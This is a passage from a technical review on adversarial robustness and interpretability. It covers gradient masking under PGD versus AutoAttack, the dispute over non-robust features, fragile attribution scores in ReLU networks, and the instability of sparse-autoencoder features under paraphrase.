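| VGG11 | 61.6% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| ResNet20 | 66.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Tsilivis and colleagues found that the networks had become extremely confident and their gradients nearly vanished around images they classified correctly. PGD then had no useful direction to follow, although adversarial examples still existed. The same thing happened with datasets that Tsilivis and colleagues had designed themselves to make networks robust. On MNIST, a network trained on one of these scored 97% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

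Li and colleagues, who also questioned whether non-robust features are real, found that some robustness survives at smaller budgets. Under AutoAttack with a 2-norm budget of 0.5, a network trained on robustified images scored 18.9%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported with PGD. The two results are compatible, because a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a 2-norm of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Li and colleagues also point out that Tsilivis and colleagues left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted or flipped copies of each image, and that doing so can make a large difference.

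The counterexample therefore holds for small perturbations, where training on robustified images gives some robustness and ordinary training on the original images gives almost none. It doesn't hold at 8/255, where Crawford and colleagues also found almost no robustness. Li and colleagues conclude that the weakness doesn't come from the data alone, and that a lasting solution may have to change both the data and how models learn from them.

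### Explanations that change under attack

Any method that lists the parts responsible for an error may itself be fragile. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews attacks on methods that score each input's contribution to an answer. In a ReLU network, a small perturbation can greatly change these scores while leaving the answer almost the same. This happens because the network's output is continuous at the boundary between two linear regions, but its gradient jumps there, and so do scores that depend on the gradient. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its list of pixel contributions is stable.

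Lists of internal features have a similar problem. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate what a block of neurons computes, on language models. They reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after, measuring overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For an autoencoder on GPT-2, the overlap averaged 0.37 when they replaced one word with a synonym, or about 11 shared features out of 20. After a full paraphrase, it averaged 0.13, or about five shared features. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture.

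A change in the features doesn't prove that the autoencoder is at fault, because the language model may also process the new sentence differently. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. They then retrained the autoencoder to match the model more closely on altered inputs, which reduced the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee stability for only two or three of the top 20 features. These results add to the doubt about the extra features that Gorton and Lewis counted in attacked photographs.

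People can draw too strong a conclusion even from a reliable experiment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a component affects a behaviour and showing what it does. In their neuroscience example, silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Silencing the region had an immediate effect partly because it disturbed other regions that receive signals from it. Neural networks can also compensate after an ablation, and how much they compensate varies with the input.

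The 16 filters in Inception-v3 might have responded directly to the perturbation, amplified a disturbance from earlier layers, or kept later layers in the range of activity that the attack depended on. Removing them could stop the original attack in all three cases. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the filters' proposed role in advance and testing predictions that would distinguish it from the others. If the filters amplify a disturbance, for example, the disturbance should already be present in their inputs, and turning the filters down by half should weaken it in later layers without changing it in earlier ones.

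They also recommend treating the choice of component as a hypothesis. Ablating single filters can reveal only the effects of single filters, even if the attack works through a pattern spread across a whole layer. Comparing the best single filter with groups of filters, and with directions that combine many filters, would test whether the filter is the right unit to blame.
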